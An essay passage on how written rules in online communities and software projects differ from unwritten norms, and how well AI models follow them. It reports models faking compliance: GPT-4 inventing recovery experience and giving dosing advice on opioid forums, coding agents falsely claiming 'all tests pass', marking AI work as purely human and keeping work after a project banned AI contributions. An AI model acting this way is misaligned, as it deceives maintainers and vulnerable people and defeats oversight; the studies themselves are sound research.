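The rules did help on some subreddits, which the average doesn't show. They raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48 on r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 on r/Games. The trained model scored 0.82 and 0.85 on the same subreddits, so the rules supplied some of the missing information but far from all of it.

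Even a broad rule like "be civil" can depend on local knowledge. On r/politics, the word "Russian" was a strong sign that moderators would remove a comment, because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. Someone who knew the rule but didn't know about these accusations could easily miss the insult.

The comparison probably somewhat understates how much of the norms the written rules contain. Kim and colleagues seem to have collected the rules years after the removals, since they had to leave out three subreddits that no longer existed. The removed comments also span ten months, while the comments used for comparison come only from October and November 2016. A model trained on this material could learn to tell the two sets apart partly by time of year, especially on a forum about a seasonal sport, and ChatGPT did not have that training.

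### When communities add rules

Moderators can write down a norm once they notice it is missing from the rules. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), a study of moderation in WhatsApp groups, reviews background research suggesting that they often notice when new members join and break a group's implicit rules. In communities with a clear hierarchy, a head moderator often decides on the change without asking the other moderators. The written rules therefore partly reflect past problems as the people in charge saw them.

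*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) reports a study of rules across thousands of subreddits. After moderators added a rule, members' opinion of how the community was run improved immediately, but the effect diminished after six months.

This may be because members get used to the new rule and stop giving the moderators credit for it, or because people find new ways to be annoying. Moderators may also add rules when a problem is at its worst, in which case opinion might have improved anyway. The result suggests that members notice and welcome new rules, but it doesn't show how much closer a new rule brings the written list to the community's norms.

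### What members reward

Removals show only what moderators reject. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied what members approve of, using the votes that raise or lower a post's score. They started with 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They compared posts with scores in the top quarter for their subreddit that month with posts in the bottom half from the same subreddit and day.

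The researchers wanted to know whether a post's wording affects its score. A well-known member might write clearly and also get votes because people recognize the name. To account for this, the researchers used each poster's account age and recent posting rate, removals, scores and awards to estimate how likely a post was to do well regardless of its wording. They then compared posts in the same subreddit with similar estimated chances.

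Comparing matched posts reveals causes only if, once posts match on everything the researchers measured, any remaining differences in wording are effectively random. This assumption, called *selection on observables*, can't be tested. Suppose that people who have repaired many radios both write more clearly about them and give better advice. Members may be voting for the advice, but the researchers would attribute the votes to the clear writing.

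Goyal and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain away their main results only if it accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. They consider such a factor implausible; the strongest one they measured accounts for about 12 percent. But they did not measure how useful or interesting a post was, which could easily matter more to voters than the age of the author's account.

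Each effect is the change in the odds of a high rating when a feature increases by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a post from the average. If a post has a 25 percent chance of a high rating, 40 percent higher odds raise that chance to about 32 percent. The largest effects came from starting a broad discussion instead of asking for specific help (43 percent higher odds) and from readable writing (40 percent higher). Posts with a larger share of questions had 29 percent lower odds.

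The researchers also trained models to predict which posts would be highly rated. They measured success by *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen highly rated post above a randomly chosen low-rated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A single model for all 100 subreddits had an AUC of 0.654, while separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.726. The five best separate models ranged from 0.848 on r/unpopularopinion to 0.921 on r/pcmasterrace, a forum for computer enthusiasts. The separate models did worse than the single model on some subreddits that centre on pictures and jokes, where the text is only part of what people vote on.

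A measure that combined supportiveness, agreement and politeness predicted very little by itself, with an AUC of only 0.573. The same three researchers had found something similar in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), which used a language model to extract values from highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. Existing measures of friendly and helpful behavior captured only 14 of the 64 values found in comments from 2016 at least moderately well.

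Goyal and colleagues then read the rules of the five subreddits with the best local models, sentence by sentence. Most of the rules concerned what people may post, how to format it and how to treat others. For example, r/gtaonline requires descriptive titles, and r/DnD asks for at least 400 characters of description with an image. The researchers checked whether the rules also mentioned the features that had raised or lowered scores:

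| Feature of a post | Change in odds of a high rating | In the five sets of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readable writing | 40% higher | Covered, mainly for titles |
| Hostile language | 5% lower | Widely covered |
| Comparisons | 3% higher | Absent |
| Hedging | 3% lower | Absent |
| Numbers | 2% higher | Absent |
| Talk about the future | 2% higher | Absent |
| Words of agreement | 2% higher | Absent |

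Goyal and colleagues call this a "policy-practice gap" and conclude that these communities have strong language norms that their rules don't contain. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Each feature missing from the rules makes only a small difference, and the rules at least partly cover readability, the most important feature listed. The local models also used more than 100 features, including the topics of the posts, so the unwritten cues in the table may not account for most of their high AUCs.

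Moderators also use rules to decide which posts to remove, while members use votes to show which posts they like. Members of r/DnD may slightly prefer posts that contain numbers, but they would hardly want moderators to remove the rest. Competent members would probably accept most low-scoring posts, so those posts don't show that the rules are underspecified. Much of the gap between the rules and the votes therefore comes from members' preferences rather than from requirements the rules leave out.

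### Popularity, habit and norms

Neither votes nor removals measure norms directly. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that votes may favor entertaining posts over informative ones. Posts full of questions get fewer votes, but that doesn't mean asking for help violates a norm.

Removals have a different bias. Moderators miss some comments and leave others to AutoModerator, a bot that can remove comments containing listed words. Moderators also have their own interests. Nearly every subreddit in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' study seemed to have a norm against criticizing or abusing moderators, and some members might not have agreed with banning criticism.

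Votes and removals are unreliable in different ways, so a norm that shows up in both is better supported. Moderators in the group of 43 subreddits removed comments that hedged too much, and voters across 100 subreddits gave slightly lower scores to posts that hedged. None of the five audited sets of rules mentioned hedging. This is decent evidence of an unwritten norm, though probably a mild one. The two measures conflict on expressions of agreement. Some moderators removed comments that did nothing but agree, while voters slightly favored posts with words of agreement. The moderators may have been keeping threads short for later readers, which is a reasonable policy, but members did not vote as if they wanted it.

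Goyal and colleagues cite a survey of 212 Reddit users by Weld and colleagues, in which quality of content made up roughly half of everything people said they valued. Among the 3,789 rules that Fiesler and colleagues sorted, only 90, or about 2 percent, were about low-quality content. Rules about topics and formatting protect quality indirectly, so the real difference is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, it seems clear that communities' rules seldom describe what members most often say they want.

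Kim and colleagues' result also partly survives the objection. Even if moderators were only following habits, the habits were regular enough for a program to learn, and the official rules didn't reveal many of them. A newcomer who wanted to keep a comment online would have had to learn those habits some other way.

None of these studies measures *a*, the share of contributions that keep the rules and are still unwelcome. To measure it, researchers would have to ask competent members for a considered verdict on each of a set of contributions that break no rule. The removals date from 2016 and 2017 and the votes from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so the results describe contributions that people wrote. The written rules could miss much more when machines write the posts, because machines might break passive norms that people had never given moderators a reason to enforce.

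### How newcomers learn the unwritten part

Newcomers benefit from seeing the rules. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Matias in which a short notice listing r/science's rules at the top of discussions raised compliance among first-time commenters by about 8 percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by about 70 percent, perhaps because people are more willing to join in when they know what is allowed.

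People have to learn the unwritten norms from experience. According to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, they read what others post, see which of their own comments get votes or replies, and find out what moderators remove. This can be discouraging. In Goyal and colleagues' data, accounts less than 90 days old had about 6 percent lower odds of a high rating than established accounts with otherwise similar posts. Readable writing raised the newer accounts' odds by 65 percent, compared with 40 percent for established accounts.

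In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether newcomers adapt to a community or keep their old habits. They used comments by 84,000 people, mostly in about 100 subreddits that were growing in 2018. In their main model, each word comes either from the subreddit's own vocabulary or from that of another subreddit where the person had been active the month before. They compared this model with one in which everyone fully adopts the local vocabulary and another in which nobody does.

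The mixed model predicted new comments best. Its average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 659, compared with 735 for full adoption and 822 for no adoption. Most of its advantage over full adoption came from August 2018. In the other six months, the two were within about 2 percent of each other. People therefore seem to take on much of the local way of writing, but the evidence that they also bring habits from elsewhere is weaker than the averages suggest.

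The researchers also looked at nine subreddits in November 2025. On r/AskHistorians, where the rules demand direct and well-sourced answers, people used a high proportion of local language. On r/pics, which has few restrictions on comments, they used much less. But r/CasualConversation had more local language than its loose rules would suggest. People there write in a recognizable conversational style that appears to be an implicit norm, which newcomers can only learn from other people's comments.

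In most of the nine subreddits, people used less local language in their first five comments than later. Vocabulary is only a rough sign of norms, since someone can learn a forum's slang and still give useless advice. The difference might also arise because people who never fitted in stopped posting, while those who stayed had always written that way. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because earlier studies reviewed by Koshy and colleagues found that the gap between newcomers and the community tends to shrink over their first few comments.

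## Whether the machines really follow the rules

Those studies describe contributions that people wrote, whereas the first premise of the argument from refusal is that machines' contributions satisfy every written rule. When researchers check one rule at a time, they find that language models keep some written rules almost perfectly and break others in a third or more of their contributions, despite their good reputation for following rules. Sometimes models break a rule but produce the signs of having kept it.

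Suppose the radio forum adds a rule that every diagnosis must be based on a voltage somebody has measured. A member who measures 212 volts and reports it complies. A language model can write "I measured 212 volts at the rectifier" without measuring anything, and a moderator skimming the post will see a plausible number. This is *apparent compliance*, in which a contribution has the features people look for when they check a rule but doesn't meet the rule as written.

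Under the argument from refusal, apparent compliance counts as a breach. The polite but useless advice about radios is a better example for the argument because it actually follows the forum's rule.

### Replies on opioid-recovery forums

In a study published in March 2026, researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reply to 17,341 requests for support posted on five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction. The prompt gave the subreddit's name and description but not its rules.

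The researchers collected norms for such replies from the subreddits' written rules, from 61 earlier articles on online health communities, and from the differences between comments that members had voted up and down. For each norm, they gave another language model, Llama 3, a definition and some labelled examples and had it judge which replies conformed. People labelled 50 replies per norm to check the model's judgments. Three specialists in substance-use research then read the same replies, looking for advice that could do harm.

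| Norm | Among the subreddits' written rules | Replies that conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't promote a clinic or other provider | Yes | 98.76% |
| Don't encourage trade in drugs or exchanges of money | Yes | 96.24% |
| Respect anonymity | Yes | 94.37% |
| Combat stigma | Yes | 71.16% |
| Don't give prescriptive guidance, such as doses | Yes | 65.01% |
| Use the community's own terms | No | 80.42% |
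| Acknowledge the person's struggles | No | 75.03% |
| Share lived experience | No | 30.02% |
| Cite credible sources | No | 5.14% |

The three rules at the top forbid things GPT-4 had little reason to do, such as advertising a clinic or selling pills. The researchers suggest that such rules may also have been common in its training data. GPT-4 kept these rules without being shown them, so the figures describe its default behavior rather than how well it follows rules it is given.

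GPT-4 broke the rule against prescriptive guidance in 34.99 percent of replies, for example by recommending specific doses or a schedule for coming off a medication. A moderator could justify removing any of these replies by citing the rule alone. The researchers also report that nearly 40 percent of replies failed to give the kind of support the person needed. For instance, GPT-4 suggested medications to someone who had asked about recovering without them.

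Some of these figures are unreliable. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, and the two lowest were for citing sources and sharing lived experience. The judge for prescriptive guidance scored 0.74. One judge marked a reply as prescriptive although it only repeated the dose the poster had mentioned. Another counted "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim of lived experience. If only 5 percent of replies cite sources, a random sample of 50 would contain two or three that do, too few to check a judge well. Even so, errors of this size can't explain the difference between 98.76 percent and 5.14 percent.

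### Conformity that does harm

The specialists found that some replies were harmful because they conformed to the community's norms. Members of these subreddits value replies from people who have been through recovery themselves. GPT-4 imitated such a reply, writing, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself." ("Subs" means Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction.) In another reply, it described starting on 2 milligrams and finding the dose a bit high, then advised the poster to try a lower one. That reply broke the written rule about doses, and the invented experience made its advice more believable.

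The automatic judge counted replies like these as following the norm of sharing lived experience. Higher conformity to this norm would have been worse, because it would have meant more fabricated experiences.

In other cases GPT-4 did follow a norm, and the reply was still bad. It told somebody who wanted to stop taking their medication that the feeling was "completely valid" and did not mention the risks. It also used words such as "addicts" and "clean", which members use themselves but which the US National Institute on Drug Abuse lists as stigmatizing. Using those words followed the norm about using the community's terms but conflicted with the rule about stigma.

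GPT-4 is an old model, and not all later models invent personal experiences. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined two forums for people who care for relatives with dementia. Three models were told to answer as a peer would, and their answers were compared with those people had written. Llama 3.1 sometimes claimed to have "been in similar situations". GPT-4o-mini tended to generalize, with phrases like "many caregivers share these feelings", while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, mostly restated what the person seemed to be feeling.

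Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2 percent of the words in people's replies, compared with 1.7 percent for Llama, 0.9 percent for MedGemma and 0.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Goel and colleagues read 1,000 human replies closely, and about a quarter described dealing with doctors, care homes, insurers or other parts of the care system. One person had learned to ask a care home about staffing and how it managed medication. On similar subjects, Llama suggested contacting a financial adviser or a social worker.

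These small models are well behind the strongest of 2026, and being told to sound like a peer encouraged fabrication. The comparison still shows that developers can avoid the fabrication, but avoiding it doesn't satisfy the norm, because GPT-4o-mini's honest generalities contain no lived experience. A model has no relatives, so it can't meet this norm without making up experiences.

### Whether coding agents read the rules

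Software projects' rules about AI allow a more current test, since many were written recently and with agents in mind. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected 106 issues from 49 projects that have such rules. Each agent received an issue to fix and a copy of the project from before the fix, including its contribution rules, and had to prepare the change and a pull request description. Nothing was sent to the real projects.

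Each issue tested one kind of rule. Some projects ban AI contributions, so the agent should have declined and cited the ban. Others require contributors to disclose their use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human. Yang and colleagues tested four combinations of agent software and model: Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

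They also tried giving the agents help. In one version, they copied the relevant rule word for word into a file that the agent loads when it starts. In another, they waited until the agent had finished, told it exactly which rule it had broken and asked it to put this right. The table gives the range across the four agents:

| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule quoted in advance | After one correction |
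|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not measurable | 0–33% |

The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5 percent), not counting files that load automatically. The agent that promised to read project guidelines more carefully after matplotlib refused its contribution seems to have been typical in this respect.

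GPT-5.5 ran required checks 92 percent of the time, but it tests its work whether or not a project demands it. A maintainer would see it following the rule, although the rule did not influence what it did. In much the same way, GPT-4 did not advertise clinics. This compliance is real, but it lasts only as long as the rule matches the agent's habits, so a project that asked for something unusual would probably not get it.

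Some agents complied only in appearance. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes disclosed that an AI had done the work but signed it as Claude, a different company's model. Some agents ticked a box in the pull request form declaring the contribution purely human. Others wrote that "all tests pass" when their command logs contained no such tests. A maintainer who looked only at the form would have found it properly filled in. After one correction, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks every time, but it disclosed truthfully only 55 percent of the time because it kept naming the wrong company.

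Bans had the least effect. With the ban quoted in advance, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 afterwards that the project did not accept AI contributions and asked it to withdraw its work, it kept the work in all 30 cases. They think agents readily follow instructions to add to their work but resist instructions to undo it, perhaps because nobody has rewarded them for stopping.

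A less worrying explanation is that the user had asked for a fix, and an agent should usually put its user's request ahead of text it finds in a project's files. That could explain the result when the rule was only quoted in a file, but it does not explain well what happened after the correction, which reached the agent as a direct message. The samples are small, however. Zero refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6 percent, and each agent had only 9 or 10 valid runs on rules about leaving a step to a human.

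Yang and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, so their results don't show that agents are worse than human newcomers, many of whom presumably skip the contribution guide too. The notice on r/science raised compliance by putting the rules where newcomers would see them, and quoting a disclosure rule also raised compliance for three of the four agents. Nothing similar worked for the bans.

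Disclosure rules can also be hard to follow. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of AI policies in popular open-source projects, 48.8 percent of the policies require disclosure and 46.6 percent give no explicit guidance on it. Those that require it may specify the pull request description, the messages attached to each change, or no place at all. Many apply only to "significant" or "substantial" use of AI. One policy forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents commonly add, so an agent that disclosed its use this way would break the project's rule.

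### Code that passes the tests

Automatic tests are the closest thing a software project has to an unambiguous rule, since a program decides whether the code passes. Agents have become very good at passing them. For the research note *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers what they thought of code that had passed.

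SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. To see how consistent their judgements were, METR also gave them 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged.

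The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human pull requests and between a third and a half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing every acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a 34 percent acceptance rate became a score of 50. On that scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code that passes the tests.

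If passing tests were a project's only written rule, the share of all submissions that pass and still get rejected would be an estimate of *a*. The true figure must be lower. Maintainers gave poor code quality as a reason for many rejections, and this category included ignoring the project's own standards, which are often in writing. Other submissions were rejected because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else, which are ordinary failures that the tests missed. Only the remaining rejections could point to an unwritten norm, and METR did not separate them out.

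A single review is a noisy measure of what competent members would decide after talking it over. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written code that their own projects had already accepted. But they rated about 85 percent of all that code as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about finishing touches.

METR warns against treating the result as a fair contest between people and machines. Each model had one attempt, while the people had usually revised their work after reviewers commented on it. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR thought better instructions could fix many of the problems.

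Some evidence suggests that the gap persisted into 2026. In June, Cognition, which makes coding agents, published a benchmark that more than 20 maintainers helped design around their own standards for merging. The best model on its hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. Because these tasks were chosen for difficulty, the score is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary pull requests, and stronger models have appeared since.

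Tests can also reject good code. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that is just as good may fail them. That would add to *b*, the share of welcome contributions that the rules shut out. The effect seems to have been small in METR's sample. When the maintainers looked at AI code that had failed the tests, they found an acceptable solution for only 1 of 27 issues.

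### Comparisons with people

*It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies in which people and machines do the same task, in this case moderation, under the same written rules. It used Regulation Room, a website where the public discussed proposed US regulations. The site's professional moderators followed a written protocol for being neutral, clear, curious and encouraging, helping people improve their comments, and drawing others into the discussion.

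The researchers turned the protocol into instructions for Llama 3 and had it answer 100 comments that the professionals had already answered. Five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) then rated each reply. They scored the model's replies higher than the professionals' on every property, including neutrality, clarity, curiosity and encouragement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overall score was 0.80 for the model and 0.63 for the professionals.

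In a second experiment, crowdworkers saw both replies to a comment and chose between them. The model's advantage disappeared. The crowdworkers preferred the professional's reply in 43 percent of judgements and the model's in 41 percent, and liked both in 15 percent. Jundi and colleagues call this a slight but statistically significant preference for the professionals. But with three judgements on each of 100 pairs, the split is about 129 choices to 123, which is close to a tie. Jundi and colleagues had also discarded one crowdworker who chose the model 98 times out of 100.

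Their explanation is that the crowdworkers may have rated the generated replies on form more than content. The generated replies were about 37 percent longer. The professionals' overall scores also correlated more strongly with whether a reply dealt with problems in the comment (0.72, compared with 0.57 for the model's). This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's scores varied less, which tends to lower a correlation.

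The lowest-rated professional reply illustrates the suspicion better. A commenter had claimed that anxious parents imagine most food allergies. The moderator answered that any data on how common or severe peanut allergies are would be useful to the Department of Transportation. The reply did badly on encouragement because it was curt and didn't thank the commenter, even though it asked for exactly the evidence the comment lacked.

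The crowdworkers were not members of the site, and they agreed very little with each other. A comparison on Wikipedia suggests that this matters. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested models on Wikipedia's written policy that articles must take a neutral point of view. When asked to rewrite biased passages, the models removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes unrelated to neutrality, such as grammar corrections. In 70 percent of cases, crowdworkers rated the models' versions as more neutral than the editors' versions.

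The same models were right only 64 percent of the time about which edits the editors considered biased, when guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that text from language models often violates the policies on neutrality, verifiable claims and original research, and one of them found its tone too positive. Whether models follow the neutrality policy better than people therefore depends on who judges neutrality. The public seems to judge it by whether the tone is calm and even, while editors also consider whether the article gives each view the weight it deserves.

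The case that machines keep written rules better than people is strongest for tone and clarity, but even there it depends on the opinion of outsiders. GPT-4 almost always followed rules against advertising or exposing somebody's identity. Members probably do worse, since some have something to sell, but the study of opioid-recovery forums gives no comparable rates for them. There is also no human figure to compare with GPT-5.5's 92 percent for running checks.

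Models most often appear to follow a rule without doing so when the rule concerns something outside the text, such as whether the contributor ran the tests or went through withdrawal. A model can report such an event whether or not it happened. Compliance with rules about the text itself, such as those on civility, format and topic, is much harder to fake because a moderator can check it by reading the post. The first premise of the argument from refusal is therefore least open to doubt when a contribution follows rules about the text and members still don't want it.

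## When following a rule exactly and everywhere is unwelcome

If members reject a machine's post that is civil and on topic, the post may lack something the rules never mentioned, or members may object to the obedience itself. People follow most rules loosely and overlook many small breaches, so a machine that follows every rule exactly and overlooks no breach may violate an expectation about how strictly anyone should take the rules. Wikipedia's editors argued about this in 2006, long before language models could write an article.

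### HagermanBot

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on talk pages, where anyone can add text and the software doesn't automatically attach the writer's name. A guideline therefore asks people to end each comment with four tildes, which the software turns into a linked name and the time. Many people forgot, and volunteers added the missing names by hand, as R. Stuart Geiger describes in a chapter of the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011). On 17 October 2006, one volunteer, ZeroOne, spent twenty minutes labelling eight comments as unsigned and naming their authors, and soon afterwards suggested that a bot could do the job.

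An editor called Hagerman wrote a bot to sign comments. Bot operators on Wikipedia need permission from a committee, the Bot Approval Group, and one of its members approved HagermanBot after about a day. No other editors took part in the discussion. The bot started just after midnight on 3 December and signed 790 comments on its first day. At ZeroOne's pace, that would have taken a person about 33 hours.

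Some people found the bot's label embarrassing, because it appeared before they'd had a chance to go back and sign. Others didn't want a bot editing messages on their own talk pages. The most persistent objector, Sensemaker, signed comments by typing "-Sensemaker" instead of tildes. The bot didn't recognize this as a signature and added its own, which Sensemaker usually removed. This happened about a dozen times in the first few days.

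Hagerman agreed within ten minutes of the request to exempt Sensemaker. He changed his mind after another editor, Fyslee, pointed out that a typed name doesn't show when somebody made a comment. Sensemaker protested in an unsigned comment, and the bot signed it.

The two sides read the guideline differently. Hagerman's supporters thought it expressed a settled standard that comments should be signed. They argued that people had been adding missing signatures for some time, and that anyone who disliked this could try to get the guideline changed. Their opponents thought signing was optional, because the guideline was not an official Wikipedia policy and said that nobody should be punished for failing to sign. Some opponents also cared more about how editors treat each other than about signatures. One of them, Sensemaker, would not have forced something unwanted on another editor for convenience,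 and asked for "the same basic courtesy".

Before the bot, volunteers corrected only a fraction of the unsigned comments, sometimes days or weeks late. An editor who thought the guideline was binding and one who thought it was optional could work together for years without noticing that they disagreed.

Rich Farmbrough, another editor, proposed a compromise on 6 December. He thought Hagerman had read the guideline correctly but should let people opt out of the bot by adding their names to a list. Farmbrough described this as part of the "bots are better behaved than people" mentality, which he thought editors needed to avoid "botophobia". Hagerman accepted the next day. There were already two ways to make his bot skip a piece of text, but he had meant them for banners and other things that need no signature. He had begged people not to use them to get around the guideline.

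The maxim that people should be able to opt out spread to other bots. Farmbrough created a tag that people could put on a page to keep bots from editing it, and programmers shared a short piece of code that made a bot skip tagged pages. The Bot Approval Group began to reject some bots that gave people no way to opt out. Farmbrough considered it quite acceptable for people to sign others' comments by hand, and he did not suggest a similar opt-out list for that.

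Most of the messages Hagerman received about HagermanBot were neutral bug reports or thanks, and the complaints came from a small but growing group. Some of these complaints were about ordinary design flaws. Fewer people would have been embarrassed, for instance, if the bot had waited an hour before signing. But that delay would not have satisfied Sensemaker, and the compromise added a norm about how a machine may enforce a guideline while leaving the guideline on signatures unchanged.

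### Speed bumps

Geiger explains the episode with an example from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science and technology. A neighborhood can slow traffic with police officers or speed bumps. An officer can wave an ambulance through, but a speed bump jolts the ambulance as hard as it jolts a reckless teenager. Replacing the officer with the bump therefore changes how the rule affects people, even if the speed limit stays the same.

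Latour thought that people could still negotiate over a speed bump. Engineers and officials decided to build it, and residents may find the public works department easier to persuade than the police. People who objected to HagermanBot could likewise argue with Hagerman instead of the bot, and he could change its code within minutes.

The comparison helps with one half of the definition of underspecified rules, the share *b* of welcome contributions that the rules shut out. Suppose a forum's rule forbids 100 harmless posts a month, but its moderators remove only 5 of them. The rule is poor, but few people have reason to complain. If a bot removes all 100, twenty times as many people have reason to complain, although neither the rule nor *b* has changed. A community may have tolerated a poor rule only because human moderators rarely enforced it.

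HagermanBot enforced a rule on other people, whereas a language model that posts on a forum only has to follow the rules itself. We can test whether strictness is the problem by imagining each machine being less strict. If HagermanBot had skipped the people who didn't want its help, most of the objections would have disappeared, as the opt-out list later showed. If the machine on the radio forum were occasionally rude or off topic, its advice about the humming transformer would still be useless. Members object to what its posts lack, so a norm against exact obedience doesn't explain why they reject them.

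### Politeness at home, work-to-rule and driverless cars

People can also cause trouble by being too correct. Harold Garfinkel had his students behave like lodgers in their own homes, being polite, using formal forms of address and speaking only when spoken to. In about four-fifths of the 49 cases he reported in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the families were bewildered. Parents and siblings asked whether the student was ill or angry, and some became angry themselves.

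The students' conduct was excellent by the standards of a written rule such as "be civil". It upset their families, who knew how the students normally talked and took the change as a sign that something was wrong. Forum members have no such history with a new account, so it can't hurt them in the same way. Still, politeness meant for strangers can be out of place among regulars, which may be one reason moderators of some subreddits removed comments that only said thank you.

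Workers can also protest by obeying rules exactly. In a work-to-rule, they stay on the job but follow every regulation to the letter and do nothing more. James C. Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how Parisian taxi drivers sometimes did this with the traffic code and brought the centre of the city to a standstill. The tactic works because the regulations never fully described the job. Employers also rely on sensible shortcuts, which workers know and can stop taking.

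In 1972, the English Court of Appeal held that British railway workers had breached their contracts by working to rule. Lord Denning found a breach because they intended to disrupt the railway. Another judge relied on an implied term that employees must serve their employer's interests faithfully. A language model that gives polite and useless advice presumably isn't trying to disrupt a forum, so Denning's reasoning doesn't apply to it, although the implied term might.

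Driverless cars are a better match on intention, since nobody programs them to annoy other drivers. One of Google's test cars got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009, the *New York Times* reported in 2015. It waited for the other cars to stop completely, as the law requires, but their drivers kept inching forward. Manufacturers have since made cars less strict. Tesla let some of its cars roll slowly through stop signs when the junction seemed clear, until pressure from the US road-safety regulator forced it to recall about 54,000 vehicles in early 2022 to remove the feature.

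By late 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had made its cars more assertive so they could cope with busy streets. That December, it recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in every state. Driverless cars' reputation for obeying the law more strictly than people do is therefore partly out of date.

A car that stops completely is a nuisance because other drivers have settled on a different rule, and everyone has to predict what everyone else will do. The car can't satisfy both the written law and the drivers' norm, because they conflict. On the radio forum, the written rules and the norms are compatible, and someone who knows radios can easily write a post that satisfies both.

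### How lenient people are when they judge a violation

People may also expect leniency because they tend to show it themselves. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. One group of online workers, who did not know about the code, said whether each feature was present in a picture or comment. A second group read the code and said whether each item violated it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

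An item with any of the three features violates the code, so the two groups should have reached the same results. But the people who had judged only the facts gave answers that implied more violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments, the material most like a real forum.

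One possible reason is that the second group knew more about the situation. The same skirt may seem short for an office but normal for a party. The researchers therefore told a third group how the facts would be used, such as to decide whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, but a gap remained.

Balagopalan and colleagues think people may give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can hurt somebody in a way that a wrong description doesn't. The researchers also trained programs on each set of answers, and those trained on the factual answers found more violations than people did under all four codes. Automated moderation tools trained on factual answers would therefore be harsher than the moderators they were supposed to imitate.

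Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the factual answers. Suppose a person wrongly reports each of three banned features 10 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, that person will wrongly report at least one feature 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, of the time. Someone who gives a single verdict on the whole picture may have fewer chances to make a mistake. However, asking people in the second group to assess the features before giving their verdict made no significant difference. Some real leniency seems likely, but the gap may exaggerate it.

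If people do judge this way, people who write a rule can make it strict because they expect whoever applies it to let close cases go. A machine that applies the same wording without that leniency enforces a stricter rule than the writers intended.

### Whether the departures are errors

Critics of lenient judges would answer that applying a rule loosely means applying it wrongly. Experiments by Posner and Saran (2025) have revived this old dispute. In *Judge AI*, they gave the model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question.

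GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students had decided similarly, but the judges had been swayed by sympathy and had followed precedent less closely. Posner and Saran tried to make the model more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but these prompts had little effect. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

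The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a second experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. Human judges and AI models had to decide which of two states' laws applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models had not become less strict.

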